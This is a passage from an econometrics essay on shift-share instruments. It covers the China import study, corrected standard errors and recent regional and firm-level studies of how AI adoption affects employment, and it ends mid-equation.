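If identification comes from the shares, measuring them ten years earlier, before employers could have reacted to the competition they expected from China, protects the China estimate from bias. Using imports by eight other rich countries does not help identification, since changing the shifts only changes the weights.

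### Which industries drive the China estimate

In their online appendix, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues calculated Rotemberg weights for the 397 industries in the China study. The five industries with the largest weights employed about 0.4 percent of workers, but their weights add up to 0.532, about half of the total positive weight of 1.067.

| Industry | Rotemberg weight | Estimate from this share alone | 95 percent interval |
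|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic computers | 0.183 | −0.619 | −1.50 to −0.20 |
| Games, toys and children's vehicles | 0.138 | −0.126 | −0.60 to 0.30 |
| Household audio and video equipment | 0.085 | 0.174 | −0.20 to 1.80 |
| Telephone and telegraph apparatus | 0.066 | −0.315 | Unbounded |
| Computer peripheral equipment | 0.060 | −0.303 | −1.20 to −0.20 |

Four of the five industries make electronics, where Chinese competition is less plausibly the main change than in low-skill industries. Electronics technology was changing quickly, and technology investment collapsed in 2001, within the 2000–2007 period that carries 98 percent of the weight. Autor, Dorn and Hanson had also worried about the computer industry and checked how sensitive their results were to it. The size of the import shifts explains less than a fifth of the variation in the weights, so a list of the industries with the most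 import growth would not have identified the ones with the most weight.

Only the computer share gives an estimate close to the overall −0.60. The weighted estimates in the table sum to −0.155, so the five industries have half of the weight but account for only about a quarter of the estimated effect. The remaining industries must average about −0.94. But most of these intervals are wide enough to include −0.60. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found the disagreement among the estimates less worrying than in a labor supply application they also examined.

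The other checks give mixed results. Computer manufacturing was concentrated in areas with more college graduates, so any other trend that affected manufacturing in educated areas could bias the estimate for that industry. To look for earlier trends, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues fixed each industry's share at its 1980 value and traced its relationship with manufacturing employment from 1970 to 2007. For computers and peripherals, employment fell sharply only after 2000, as expected if Chinese imports were the cause, but the relationship was also significant in 1980. For toys, audio and video equipment, and telephones, employment was moving differently before the surge in imports.

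They also combined the shares in other ways. When shares are valid and the effect is the same everywhere, the choice of method should make little difference to the estimate. Standard two-stage least squares with every share as a separate instrument gave −0.21, and a version corrected for the bias that many instruments cause gave −0.29. Two estimators related to maximum likelihood gave −1.13 and −1.94, the second with a standard error of 3.33.

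### What a failed overidentification test proves

An overidentification test formalizes this comparison by checking whether the estimates from different instruments differ by more than chance would explain. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues ran three versions of the test on the China data, and all three decisively rejected the hypothesis that the estimates differ only by chance.

If another $1,000 of imports per worker has the same effect everywhere, a rejection means that at least one share is invalid, though the test doesn't identify which. But the effect may well vary. A town where laid-off workers can easily find warehouse jobs will lose less employment than one where they can't, and the toy share and the computer share put weight on different towns. Valid shares could then give different estimates, each correct for its own mix of towns, so a rejection alone doesn't show that any share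 is invalid.

Nor does a failed test of the shares refute the shift-based defense of the China study, which doesn't need valid shares.

Differing effects can also distort the overall estimate when every share satisfies parallel trends. de Chaisemartin and Lei (2021), in *More Robust Estimators for Instrumental-Variable Panel Designs*, showed that regressions like the one in the China study can give some places a negative weight, because the comparison group is exposed too. Take cities A and B again, with exposures of 0.20 and 0.096, and suppose that they would have grown equally without AI. If β_A and β_B are the effects per unit of exposure in each city, the estimated slope is

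(0.20 β_A − 0.096 β_B) / 0.104 ≈ 1.92 β_A − 0.92 β_B

Suppose β_A is −5 and β_B is −12. AI then lowers growth by 1.0 percentage point in A and about 1.15 points in B. Growth falls more in B despite its lower exposure, so the estimate is about +1.5. This would suggest that AI creates jobs, although it reduced growth in both cities.

Negative weights are harmless if the effect is the same everywhere, or if its variation is unrelated to the weights. Otherwise the coefficient may not describe the average effect in any group of places. De Chaisemartin and Lei therefore proposed an alternative estimator that is more robust to differing effects and applied it to the China study. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had thought negative weights on particular places unlikely in these data, because the negative Rotemberg weights add up to only −0.067. They assumed that each single-share estimate is itself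 a proper average of local effects.

Random shifts would largely solve the problem of negative weights. Borusyak and colleagues explain that the weights can't be negative if the shifts are as good as random, are unrelated to one another, and never lower the treatment in places where they should raise it. A place with low exposure could then just as easily have had high exposure, so its effect isn't systematically subtracted from the estimate. Studies that rely on parallel trends can still have negative weights.

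### Card's immigration study

David Card's 2009 study of immigration is a better case for relying on the shares. Card wanted to know how easily employers substitute immigrants for native workers, which determines how much immigrants' relative wages fall when their relative numbers rise. Comparing cities directly would mislead, because immigrants move to places where demand for them is strong. The instrument combines where immigrants from 38 countries or groups of countries lived in 1980 with how many people arrived from each between 1990 and 2000. New arrivals tend to settle where earlier ones from the same country live, so a national increase in Mexican immigration affects Los Angeles more than Pittsburgh.

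For workers with a high school education, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that Mexico has a weight of 0.482, followed by El Salvador with 0.054. The estimate therefore largely compares cities that had many Mexican immigrants in 1980 with cities that had few, a possibility Card had acknowledged. The correlation between the weights and the size of the inflows is 0.99, compared with 0.43 between weights and shifts in the China study.

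Because the Mexican share carries so much of the weight, the assumption is easy to examine. The Mexican share in 1980 did not predict the wage gap between immigrants and natives in 1980 or 1990, but did predict it in 2000, after the large inflow of the 1990s. The overall estimate of −0.04 means that a 10 percent increase in immigrants' hours relative to natives' lowered immigrants' relative wage by about 0.4 percent. The five countries with the most weight give similar estimates, between −0.023 and −0.067. The standard overidentification test found no significant disagreement among the estimates from different countries (p = 0.22), but two other versions of the test did.

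The results for college-educated workers show why passing the test isn't enough. The standard test found even less disagreement among the instruments (p = 0.54). But the Philippines had the largest weight, 0.151, and its 1980 share was related to the wage gap about as strongly in 1980 and 1990 as in 2000, so the relationship doesn't seem to reflect anything specific to the 1990s. If the same cities had always offered immigrants different wages, or had received similar inflows in earlier decades, all the shares could be biased in the same direction, and an overidentification test wouldn't detect the bias because the instruments would still agree.

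### Tailored and generic shares

The two studies differ in what their shares expose a place to. Borusyak and colleagues call a share tailored if it exposes a place to changes in the cause under study but not to the many other changes that might affect the outcome. A city's 1980 Filipino population determines how much new immigration from the Philippines affects it, and few other national events affect a city in proportion to that population. A tailored share can still be invalid. For example, a city where many employers speak Spanish may have had persistently strong demand for Mexican workers, which would affect both its 1980 share and its wages in 2000.

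The age distribution of a region's population can also provide tailored shares. In a 2024 study, Mohnen asked whether young workers suffer when older ones retire later. Each share is the fraction of a region's 45-to-80-year-olds who are a given age, and each shift is the national retirement rate at that age. A region with many 64-year-olds will soon have many retirements, whatever happens to its industries. The age shares passed an overidentification test, and other ways of combining them gave similar results.

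Industry shares are generic because they measure a town's exposure to anything that happens to an industry. A town's furniture share exposes it to Chinese furniture, but also to furniture-making machines, lumber prices and changes in home building. Borusyak and colleagues point out that if both the China study and Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of industrial robots relied on the shares, they would be using essentially the same instruments, lagged industry shares, for different causes. Each study would require the furniture share to affect employment through only one channel, imports in the China study and robots in the robot study. If both imports and robots matter, neither assumption holds unless each study successfully controls for every other cause.

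Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues are less pessimistic. They think an economist could use knowledge of particular industries to keep only those in which Chinese productivity clearly drove import growth. The shares would still be generic in principle, but the economist could more easily check whether anything else important had happened to the remaining industries.

### Occupation shares in AI studies

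Occupation shares are generic too. The fraction of a city's workers who are programmers measures its exposure to AI that writes code, and equally to every other change in demand for programmers. Several such changes happened close together. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, which tends to hurt companies whose value depends on profits far in the future. Remote work made it easier to hire in other cities or countries, and programming is among the easiest jobs to move abroad.

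Any of these could look like an effect of AI. Suppose AI had no effect on employment in the three cities, and they would have grown equally if the end of the hiring boom had not cut programmers' jobs by 5 percent everywhere. Those cuts would lower employment growth by 0.5 percentage points in A and 0.1 points in B and C. A regression of growth on AI exposure would then give a slope of about −3.8, more than three-quarters of the −5 in the example.

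Some of these changes also affect the comparison group. When office workers stay home, restaurants near their offices sell fewer lunches. Cities with many programmers and clerks could then lose jobs for cooks as well, and a regional study would count those losses as an effect of AI.

An economist could try to control for interest rates, for example, by building a second shift-share variable from the same occupation shares, with each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates as the shift. This works only if that sensitivity is measurable and differs enough from the AI scores. If programmers rank near the top on both, the two causes are hard to tell apart. Controlling for the city's total share of office workers, in line with Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' advice to control for broader industry groups, would remove changes that affected all office work equally, but not a slump specific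 to software.

Checking earlier trends helps less for AI than it did for Mexican immigration. Similar employment growth among programmers and cooks from 2015 to 2019 wouldn't show how each group would respond to an interest rate increase that came in the same year as ChatGPT. Including 2020 to 2022 brings in the pandemic, which affected the two groups in opposite ways.

Studies that compare occupations before and after ChatGPT allow the fewest checks. Their single exposure score has a Rotemberg weight of one, and there is no second instrument for an overidentification test. Replacing a capability score with a usage share would provide a second estimate, but if programmers rank high on both measures, a slump in software hiring would bias both estimates in the same direction.

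## Standard errors when units share the same exposure

A slump in software hiring biases an estimate of AI's effect if it hits the occupations that use AI most. Even when such events are unrelated to exposure and the estimate is right on average, they can make its standard error much too small. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, so researchers who understate it may mistake noise for an effect. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, showed how serious this problem is with a placebo experiment in which the true effect was zero by construction.

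### A placebo experiment with random shifts

"Shift-Share Designs: Theory and Inference" uses real data from 722 commuting zones on employment shares in 396 manufacturing industries in 1990 and on changes in employment and wages between 2000 and 2007. It assigns each industry a random shift, calculates every zone's exposure and regresses the outcomes on that exposure. It repeats this procedure for a total of 30,000 runs.

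Random numbers can't have affected employment, so any significant effect in these runs is a false positive. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent should produce about 1,500 of them in the 30,000 runs. The table shows how often each method produced one.

| Outcome, 2000–2007 | Robust | Clustered by state | Exposure-robust | Exposure-robust, null imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | 48.5% | 38.1% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
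| Manufacturing employment | 55.7% | 44.8% | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| Non-manufacturing employment | 23.2% | 17.6% | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Average wage | 47.3% | 34.2% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Manufacturing wage | 26.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Non-manufacturing wage | 45.4% | 33.7% | 7.8% | 4.5% |

The first two columns show the usual methods. Robust standard errors treat zones as independent, while clustering by state allows errors to be correlated among zones in the same state. Both methods greatly understated how much the estimates varied. For the employment rate, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.00, but the median robust standard error was 0.73 and the median state-clustered one was 0.92. Researchers using these methods would have reported an effect on employment in more than a third of the 30,000 datasets, even though the shifts were artificial.

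Using more units did not lower the false positive rate. When Adão and colleagues replaced commuting zones with counties, which are smaller and more numerous, the rate with robust standard errors stayed at about 47 percent for total employment and rose to 65.5 percent for manufacturing.

### Why distant towns have related errors

Suppose the random draw gives furniture a high number. Every furniture town then has high exposure, whether it is in North Carolina or Mississippi. If people were buying less furniture in those years, all these towns lost jobs together. The regression treats each of these dozens of towns as separate evidence that exposure does harm, even though their losses all reflect one coincidence between furniture's random number and the industry's bad years.

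Clustering standard errors by state allows for correlation among towns within North Carolina, but not between those towns and towns in Mississippi. It works only to the extent that shocks follow state lines. When Adão and colleagues added an artificial shock common to all zones in a state, the false positive rate with state clustering fell from about 38 to 30 percent, because more of the correlation was now within states.

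The unobserved shocks can also work through channels other than industries. A currency crisis in Mexico sends workers to particular American cities, and if those cities also have similar industries, cities with similar exposure will have correlated errors. In one simulation, the unobserved shocks worked through shares whose correlation with the industry shares was only 0.18, and the usual methods still gave false positives about 12 percent of the time.

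### The corrected formula

The correction follows from writing out the estimation error. In the simplest case, the economist regresses the outcome directly on exposure z_i, with no controls and with all variables measured from their means. The estimate then misses the true effect by

β̂ − β = Σ_i z_i ε_i / Σ_i z_i²

Replacing z_i with Σ_k s_ik g_k turns the numerator into a sum over industries:

Σ_i z_i ε_i = Σ_k g_k R_k, where R_k = Σ_i s_ik ε_i

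R_k adds up the unexplained part of the outcome in every place, giving more weight to places with more of industry k. If the shifts are random, independent of one another and zero on average, the variance of this sum is the sum of the separate variances. Estimating each with g_k² and the regression residuals ε̂_i gives the exposure-robust standard error:

SE(β̂) = √(Σ_k g_k² R̂_k²) / Σ_i z_i²

The robust formula has Σ_i z_i² ε̂_i² under the square root instead. It squares each town's residual before adding, whereas the corrected formula adds first. If ten towns make only furniture and each has employment growth one point below the regression's prediction, the robust formula gives 10 and the corrected formula gives 100, making furniture's contribution to the variance ten times as large. The corrected formula needs no assumption about which towns have related errors, because all the randomness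 comes from the shifts.

With control variables, z_i becomes the part of exposure that the controls don't explain. The economist then regresses z_i on the shares to recover the matching part of each shift, which requires at least as many regions as industries. With an instrument, the denominator becomes the absolute value of Σ_i z_i x_i.

Residuals from a fitted regression are imprecise estimates of the true errors, so Adão and colleagues also offer a version that imposes the null hypothesis. It calculates the residuals as if β had a particular value, tests that value, and builds the confidence interval from all the values the test does not reject. In the placebo experiment, the false positive rate was just below 5 percent with this version and between 7.5 and 9.1 percent with the simpler one.

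Researchers can avoid the special formula by running the regression with one row per industry, which Borusyak and colleagues proved gives the same coefficient. Ordinary software then produces valid standard errors because the rows are the units that received the shifts. These standard errors can also allow for shifts that are related across similar industries or over time.

### How much the China intervals widen

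Adão and colleagues applied the correction to the China study with its original controls. The coefficient for manufacturing employment stays at −0.60, but the 95 percent interval changes:

| Method | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| Robust | −0.78 to −0.41 |
| Clustered by state | −0.79 to −0.40 |
| Exposure-robust | −0.84 to −0.35 |
| Exposure-robust, null imposed | −1.01 to −0.36 |

The simpler correction makes the interval 26 percent wider than state clustering does, and imposing the null makes it 65 percent wider. Averaged across six employment and wage outcomes, the increases are 24 and 65 percent. Every effect that was significant with state clustering remained significant, though larger effects became harder to rule out. For total employment, the coefficient is −0.77 and the widest interval runs from −1.69 to −0.39.

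This is much less than the placebo experiment might suggest. The placebo regressions had no control variables, and the China study's long list of controls probably absorbs many of the shocks that towns with similar industries share.

The correction hardly matters in another application, which uses Bartik's instrument to estimate how local wages respond to local employment. The state-clustered interval is 0.60 to 1.01, and the widest corrected one is 0.59 to 1.02. Adão and colleagues suggest that the instrument's shift, national industry growth, already captures most of what happens to an industry, so little remains in the errors to correlate them across areas. Growth in Chinese imports captures much less of what happens to an industry, and the same is probably true of AI use and occupations, so the correction is likely to matter in AI studies.

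Correcting the standard errors can also change a study's conclusions. When Park replicated Colantone and Stanig's study of Chinese imports and elections in Europe, the findings were no longer statistically significant under correct procedures, which in that case included transforming the shifts.

### Few, dominant or related shifts

The corrected formula works when the sum Σ_k g_k R_k has many independent terms and none of them dominates. It fails in the extreme case of a single shift. In any regression, β̂ is set so that Σ_i z_i ε̂_i is zero. With one shift that sum is just g_1 R̂_1, so R̂_1 must be zero, and the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero however uncertain the estimate is. With the null imposed, the test statistic is always 1 or −1, which never reaches the 1.96 needed for significance, so the confidence interval includes every possible effect.

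Adão and colleagues reran the placebo experiment under less favorable conditions. The rates below are for total employment.

| Shifts | Robust | Clustered by state | Exposure-robust | Exposure-robust, null imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 broad industries | 70.6% | 56.1% | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| 396 industries plus one for all non-manufacturing | 92.0% | 89.6% | 77.2% | 76.3% |
| 396 industries, with identical shifts within each broad industry | 68.4% | 48.1% | 31.2% | 35.7% |
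| 331 occupations | 83.5% | 62.4% | 24.9% | 4.0% |

In the second row, non-manufacturing makes up 77.5 percent of employment in the average zone and has its own random shift. Exposure then depends mostly on whether that shift is higher or lower than the typical manufacturing shift, and the other 396 shifts hardly matter. Adão and colleagues advise leaving such a large sector out of the exposure variable, so that its shocks enter the error term, where the formula can account for them. Doing so brought the two corrected rates back to 7.9 and 4.6 percent. However, if effects differ between sectors, omitting the sector also changes which effect the study measures.

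When shifts are related, the economist can cluster them by adding up g_k R̂_k within each group of related industries before squaring. This lowers the corrected rates in the third row to 6.3 and 5.2 percent. The groups have to be broad enough to contain the related shifts. When shifts were partly related across much larger groups, clustering by the 20 broad industries still left a false positive rate above 40 percent. If one common force drives all the shifts, clustering can't help, and the economist has to estimate that force and control for it. This might well be true of AI use, since one new model release can raise use in hundreds of occupations at once.

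The last row of the table matters most for AI. With 331 occupations, the simpler correction did worse than it had with 20 industries. Imposing the null kept false positives at 4 percent, but the typical confidence interval was more than three times as wide as it needed to be, given the actual spread of the estimates. That spread was more than four times as large as with industries. The likely reason is that commuting zones differ much less in their occupations than in their industries, so a regional AI study with hundreds of occupations may still have little variation between zones to compare.

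### Randomization inference

When there are too few shifts for the formula, economists can simulate the chance variation instead. To test the hypothesis that β equals b, Alvarez, Ferman and Oliveira (2022), in *Randomization Inference Tests for Shift-Share Designs*, subtract b times the cause from each outcome. If the hypothesis is true, what remains doesn't depend on the shifts. They then draw new shifts, either from an assumed distribution or by shuffling the real ones among industries, and recalculate exposure with the real shares. For each draw, they divide the gap between the estimate and b by its null-imposed standard error. They reject the hypothesis if the value from the real data falls in the tails of the simulated values.

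The test is valid with any number of shifts, provided that the effect is the same everywhere and the simulated shifts are drawn from a process that resembles the one behind the real shifts. Dividing the test statistic by its standard error keeps the test approximately valid when there are many shifts, even if the assumed distribution is wrong. An earlier proposal by Borusyak and Hull did not ensure this.

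Shuffling usage scores across all occupations would be hard to justify in AI studies because it assumes that roofers could just as easily have had programmers' score. Shuffling only among similar office occupations is easier to defend but leaves fewer possible arrangements. With three occupations there are only six, so a one-sided p-value can't fall below 1/6.

The placebo experiment is also a useful check. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) combines real outcomes and shares with random shifts in the same way to assess both cluster-robust and shift-share methods. An AI study could do this with little effort by replacing its exposure scores with random numbers and counting how often its own regression finds an effect.

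### When the usual errors are enough

Studies that rely on exogenous shares don't need the correction. The usual standard errors fail when unobserved shocks reach towns through the same shares that determine their exposure. Assuming exogenous shares rules out such shocks, because they would break parallel trends. Borusyak and colleagues therefore recommend conventional robust or clustered standard errors for these studies.

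Conventional standard errors are therefore only as credible as the shares. Generic shares, such as those of industries or occupations, call for caution because the placebo results show that real employment data contain many shocks that follow industry lines. A researcher who reports conventional standard errors with occupation shares assumes that no such shocks remain after the controls.

Studies that compare occupations before and after ChatGPT can't base their standard errors on the timing of the shift either. In the online appendix to their practical guide, Borusyak and colleagues discuss Nunn and Qian's study of American food aid and conflict, in which each year's wheat harvest is a single shift common to all recipient countries. If identification comes from the harvests, the regression is in effect a time series with one observation per year, however many countries it covers. ChatGPT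 was released only once, so there is no such series. The standard errors in the ChatGPT studies account for chance differences between occupations, but not for the possibility that something else happened in late 2022.

### Counting occupations instead of workers

With data on individual workers, each worker has one occupation, so the share is 1 for that occupation and 0 for all others. The corrected formula then reduces to ordinary clustering by occupation, which is consistent with the general rule that one should cluster at the level where exposure varies.

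A short calculation shows how much this matters. Take N workers spread evenly over G occupations, half of them exposed to AI and half not, and compare the average change in hours worked. Each worker's change has an individual part with standard deviation σ_w and a part common to everyone in the occupation with standard deviation σ_o. The standard error of the difference between exposed and unexposed workers is

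SE = √(4σ_w² / N + 4σ_o² / G)

Suppose there are a million workers in 100 occupations, σ_w is 30 percentage points and σ_o is 3. The common part then accounts for only 1 percent of the variation between workers. But

SE = √(4 × 900 / 1,000,000 + 4 × 9 / 100) = √(0.0036 + 0.36) ≈ 0.60

A robust standard error that treats all one million workers as independent would be 0.06, a tenth of the correct figure. If exposed workers' hours fell by 2 points relative to the others, the researcher would report an estimate 33 standard errors from zero instead of 3.3.

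With ten million workers, the correct standard error would still be 0.60, because the extra workers reduce only the first term, which is already tiny. With 400 occupations, the standard error would be about half as large, at about 0.31. If the occupations instead come in 20 groups of five, and those within a group always rise and fall together, as programmers and web developers might, G is effectively 20 and the standard error is 1.34. The same 2-point fall is then 1.5 standard errors from zero and no longer significant. When occupations differ in size, their effective number replaces G.

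The 13.1 million person-years in Yin and Ogut's regression are therefore little guide to its precision. Clustering by state wouldn't help much in such data either, because every state has roughly the same occupations. A bad year for programmers shifts the comparison by a similar amount in all fifty states, but state clustering captures only the differences between states.

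## AI adoption across regions and firms

Studies that compare regions or firms have many shifts, unlike before/after comparisons of occupations, so economists can test the estimates in more ways. The two regional studies below mostly cover the years before chatbots, when AI in business meant machine learning, image recognition and similar tools. Both take their design from a study of industrial robots.

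### The robot study

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated how robots affected employment and wages across American commuting zones. The shares are the fractions of a zone's workers in each industry, and the shifts are the increases in each industry's use of robots. As in the China study, the instrument takes its shifts from other rich countries, combining robot adoption in European industries with employment shares from 1970.

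According to WITA's research summary *Robots and jobs*, one more robot per thousand workers between 1990 and 2007 lowered a commuting zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.37 percentage points and its wages by 0.73 percent relative to other zones, or about six jobs per robot. The published national estimates, which MIT Sloan reports, are smaller, at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 percent, or about 400,000 jobs in total. The national estimates also rely on a model of trade between zones.

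The robot data distinguish just 19 broad sectors, and adoption was highest in carmaking and a few other heavily mechanized industries, such as chemicals and metal products, so the car industry probably has a large Rotemberg weight. Detroit's carmakers were also losing customers to foreign brands in these years. Using European data to measure robot adoption doesn't solve this problem, because European carmakers bought many robots too. With so few sectors, one such coincidence can bias the result.

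Two findings by Acemoglu and Restrepo make the coincidence less likely. The zones most exposed to robots after 1990 had not followed different trends before then. Exposure to robots was also only weakly correlated with exposure to Chinese imports, so the two studies are not simply measuring the same decline. But neither finding rules out a problem specific to carmaking that got worse after 1990.

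### Growth in AI-related jobs, 2000 to 2020

AI use in a commuting zone is much harder to measure than the number of robots. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) tracked employment of the people who build and run AI software. From a list of software that employers ask for in job postings, they picked 54 programs used for machine learning and data work, then identified 19 occupations that require them. Some are closely related to AI, such as data scientists and statisticians, but the list also includes network administrators and computer support specialists. They measured a zone's AI adoption as the growth of employment in these occupations over a decade, divided by the zone's total employment in 2000.

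The instrument's shares are each zone's 1980 employment shares in 188 industries. The shifts are the national growth of AI-related jobs in each industry, relative to that industry's employment in 2000. The industries span the whole economy, so the design avoids the problem of incomplete shares in the China study.

A one-unit increase in the instrument raised AI adoption by 9.6 units and lowered the employment-to-population ratio by 15.3 units. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the main estimate, −1.594. This implies that the average zone's employment-to-population ratio would have grown by about 0.6 percentage points more per decade without AI adoption. About half of all Americans have jobs, so one more AI-related job per 100 workers is roughly half a job per 100 residents. The estimate therefore means that a zone's total employment fell by about three jobs, relative to other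 zones, for each AI-related job it gained.

The first-stage coefficient of 9.6 is surprisingly large. The instrument and the cause are measured in the same units, so the coefficient would be close to 1 if local industries had followed national ones. Perhaps technology jobs grew fastest in places that already specialized in them. In that case, the instrument distinguishes technology hubs from other places, and anything else that affected those hubs could bias the estimate.

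The table shows how the estimate changes with the specification. The last column measures how well the instrument predicts AI adoption. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 10 means the instrument is too weak.

| Specification | Coefficient | Standard error | First-stage F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −1.594 | 0.377 | 28.0 |
| Only regional and decade effects as controls | −0.671 | 0.157 | 73.8 |
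| Without the tenth of industries with the largest shifts | −1.945 | 0.656 | 14.1 |
| Without the tenth of zones with the most AI adoption | −2.536 | 1.274 | 20.6 |
| Shifts calculated without the zone itself | −2.222 | 1.132 | 12.3 |
| Separate trend for each zone | −1.299 | 0.438 | 48.9 |
| Separate effect for each state in each decade | −1.202 | 0.330 | 19.7 |
| Controls for computers, software, other capital, value added and offshoring | −2.185 | 0.660 | 13.9 |

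The sign of the estimated effect never changes. AI adoption did not predict employment changes in the two decades before 2000, and exposure-robust standard errors hardly differ from the usual ones. These results are better than those of many shift-share studies.

Bonfiglioli and colleagues say they rely on the shifts rather than the shares. If the shifts were as good as random, adding controls should barely change the estimate, but it more than doubles. The shifts also come from the United States, so an American boom or slump in one industry affects both the instrument and local jobs. Leaving out the zone's own workers does not remove the effect of the boom or slump, because it affects other zones too.

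A few industries also dominate the shifts. AI-related jobs in computer systems design grew by 2.4 percent of the industry's initial employment per decade, 14 times the figure for the industry ranked tenth. Cities that specialized in computing had unusually high employment in 2000, at the peak of the dot-com boom, and were likely to lose ground afterward even without AI. The separate trend for each zone is partly meant to account for this, and it lowers the estimate by only about a fifth.

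The design is harder to defend through the shares, because industry shares are generic. The closest thing to a test is to drop the industries with the largest shifts, and the estimate holds up. This removes much of the technology sector, but the estimate could still reflect the many other changes that affected business services and finance over twenty years.

A more basic concern is that the study may not measure AI at all. Half of the data come from 2000 to 2010, when few firms used AI, and growth in the number of network administrators reflects computing in general. Bonfiglioli and colleagues repeated the analysis with data scientists as the only AI occupation and found an effect of nearly the same size. This partly eases the concern, but data scientists made up only 0.01 percent of employment in 2020, and they probably work in the same cities as the other 18 occupations.

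### Who lost jobs

Bonfiglioli and colleagues find that employment fell among workers without a bachelor's degree and rose among graduates in science and technology occupations, and they conclude that AI favors technical skills. But nearly all of the gain for technical graduates could be the AI-related jobs themselves, since these are mostly in technology occupations. One more AI-related job per 100 workers adds about 0.5 jobs per 100 residents by definition, and the estimated gain for technical graduates is 0.58.

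Manufacturing accounts for about 45 percent of the employment loss, although the AI adoption behind the estimate took place almost entirely in services. Service firms that use AI may buy less from local factories. Factories may also have left growing technology hubs because rents and wages rose there. In that case, the jobs would have disappeared because technology firms expanded nearby, without AI doing any of the factories' work.

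### AI adoption by industry, 2010 to 2021

Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, measured adoption more directly, using a US Census Bureau survey that asked firms in 2021 whether they used five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and automated vehicles. An industry's adoption rate is the percentage of its firms that use each technology, averaged over the five. Huang assumed adoption was zero in 2010 and assigned the rates for 47 industries to commuting zones according to where each industry's workers were in 2010.

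The instrument replaces both the shifts and the shares in the exposure measure. Its shifts are adoption rates in the European Union, which should not reflect conditions specific to American industries. Its shares date from 1990, before most firms had the information technology that later made AI easier to adopt. The first-stage F-statistic is 58.2, so the instrument predicts American exposure well.

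The employment coefficient is −7.511, with a standard error of 3.067. In a zone with AI exposure one standard deviation higher, the employment-to-population ratio fell by about 1 percentage point relative to other zones, and the average wage fell by 2.3 percent, although the wage effect is only marginally significant. The results were similar when Huang ended the period in 2019, before the pandemic. Using 1995 shares shrank the employment coefficient to −5.699 and made it only marginally significant.

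Using European shifts is an advantage over Bonfiglioli and colleagues' design, but the European data distinguish only 27 industries, so the effective number of shifts must be below 27. As in the China study, the instrument also can't remove changes common to all rich countries. For example, publishing and computer services have high AI adoption, but cloud computing and online advertising also changed both industries a great deal in these years.

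Huang clustered standard errors by state only, and the employment estimate is 2.4 standard errors from zero. If an exposure-robust correction increased the standard error by 26 percent, as it did in the China study, the estimate would be 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of significance at the 5 percent level.

The test for earlier trends is more reassuring. AI exposure had no significant relationship with employment changes from 1980 to 2010. The 95 percent interval extends to about −7, as large as the main estimate, but it covers thirty years instead of eleven. Per decade, the largest earlier decline within that interval is about a third of the estimated effect. The test could still miss a decline that began after 2000, because it measures only the total change over thirty years.

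The size of the estimate is harder to accept. One standard deviation of exposure is 0.13 percentage points of firms, so the estimate implies that one more adopting firm per thousand lowers the employment-to-population ratio by about 0.75 points relative to other zones. There are roughly 35 working-age Americans for every firm with employees, so this amounts to about 260 jobs per adopting firm, or about 50 if each adopter uses only one of the five technologies. Adopters are larger than average, but the typical American firm has far fewer workers than either figure. AI adoption is probably a proxy for broader changes in the same industries.

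The two studies also differ on who was affected. Huang found the clearest losses among people under 26 and over 45. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that workers aged 25 to 44 accounted for nearly 90 percent of the loss and that older workers were unaffected. This may be partly because Huang divided each age group's employment by that group's population, while Bonfiglioli and colleagues divided it by the whole population. Their measure for workers aged 25 to 44 therefore also falls if people in that age group move away or the rest of the population grows faster.

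These designs would not be easy to repeat with data on chatbots. Economists could use smaller areas, such as neighborhoods, but this would add units without adding shifts. Many residents' jobs would also depend on employers outside the neighborhood. And people can use a chatbot without their employer buying anything or hiring specialists, so a neighborhood's mix of industries might predict chatbot use poorly.

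### Comparing jobs within firms

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured AI exposure separately for each firm and task. They searched LinkedIn profiles for workers who described building AI applications for their employers between 2014 and 2023, and used a language model to extract about a million specific uses of AI. They compared the wording of each use with O*NET's task descriptions, and counted a task as exposed to a use if the similarity between the two was in the top 5 percent of all pairs.

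Two people in the same occupation can have different exposure to AI because their employers use it for different tasks. JPMorgan's AI applications include forecasting and fraud detection, which overlap with the tasks of financial specialists. Many of Walmart's applications deal with pricing and supply chains, which matter more to purchasing managers.

The first test is whether firms' demand for exposed work fell, measured by how often their job postings mention skills linked to each task. The strictest comparison is between tasks of the same occupation in the same firm and year, after removing each task's trend across all firms. For JPMorgan's analysts, for example, it shows whether mentions of fraud modeling skills declined more than mentions of client communication skills, beyond the general decline in each. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered mentions of the related skills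 by about 2 percent over five years.

This evidence is closer to displacement, as defined here, than anything in the regional studies. It is still indirect, because a job posting doesn't show how workers spend their time. A firm might also automate a task it already planned to do less of, and this part of the study has no instrument to rule that out.

### Why exposed jobs need not disappear

Less demand for a task doesn't necessarily mean less demand for the worker. Hampole and colleagues derived an equation for employment growth in occupation o at firm f, which in simplified form is

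Δ log N_of = a m_of + b C_of + c F_f + A

m_of is the average exposure of the job's tasks, and C_of is how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks. F_f is the firm's overall use of AI, and A is the effect of AI on the whole economy. The expected signs are negative for a and positive for b and c.

The concentration of AI exposure within a job matters because workers can switch to their other tasks. For example, two jobs might each have two equally important tasks. In the first job, both tasks have an exposure of 0.3. In the second, one has an exposure of 0.6 and the other has 0. The average is 0.3 in both jobs, but the concentration, measured as the variance across tasks, is 0 in the first and 0.09 in the second. The worker in the second job can spend more time on the task that AI doesn't do, and may become more valuable to the firm.

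### An instrument from university hiring

Hampole and colleagues built an instrument for F_f from the fact that firms tend to keep hiring from the same universities:

p_f = Σ_u w_fu a_u

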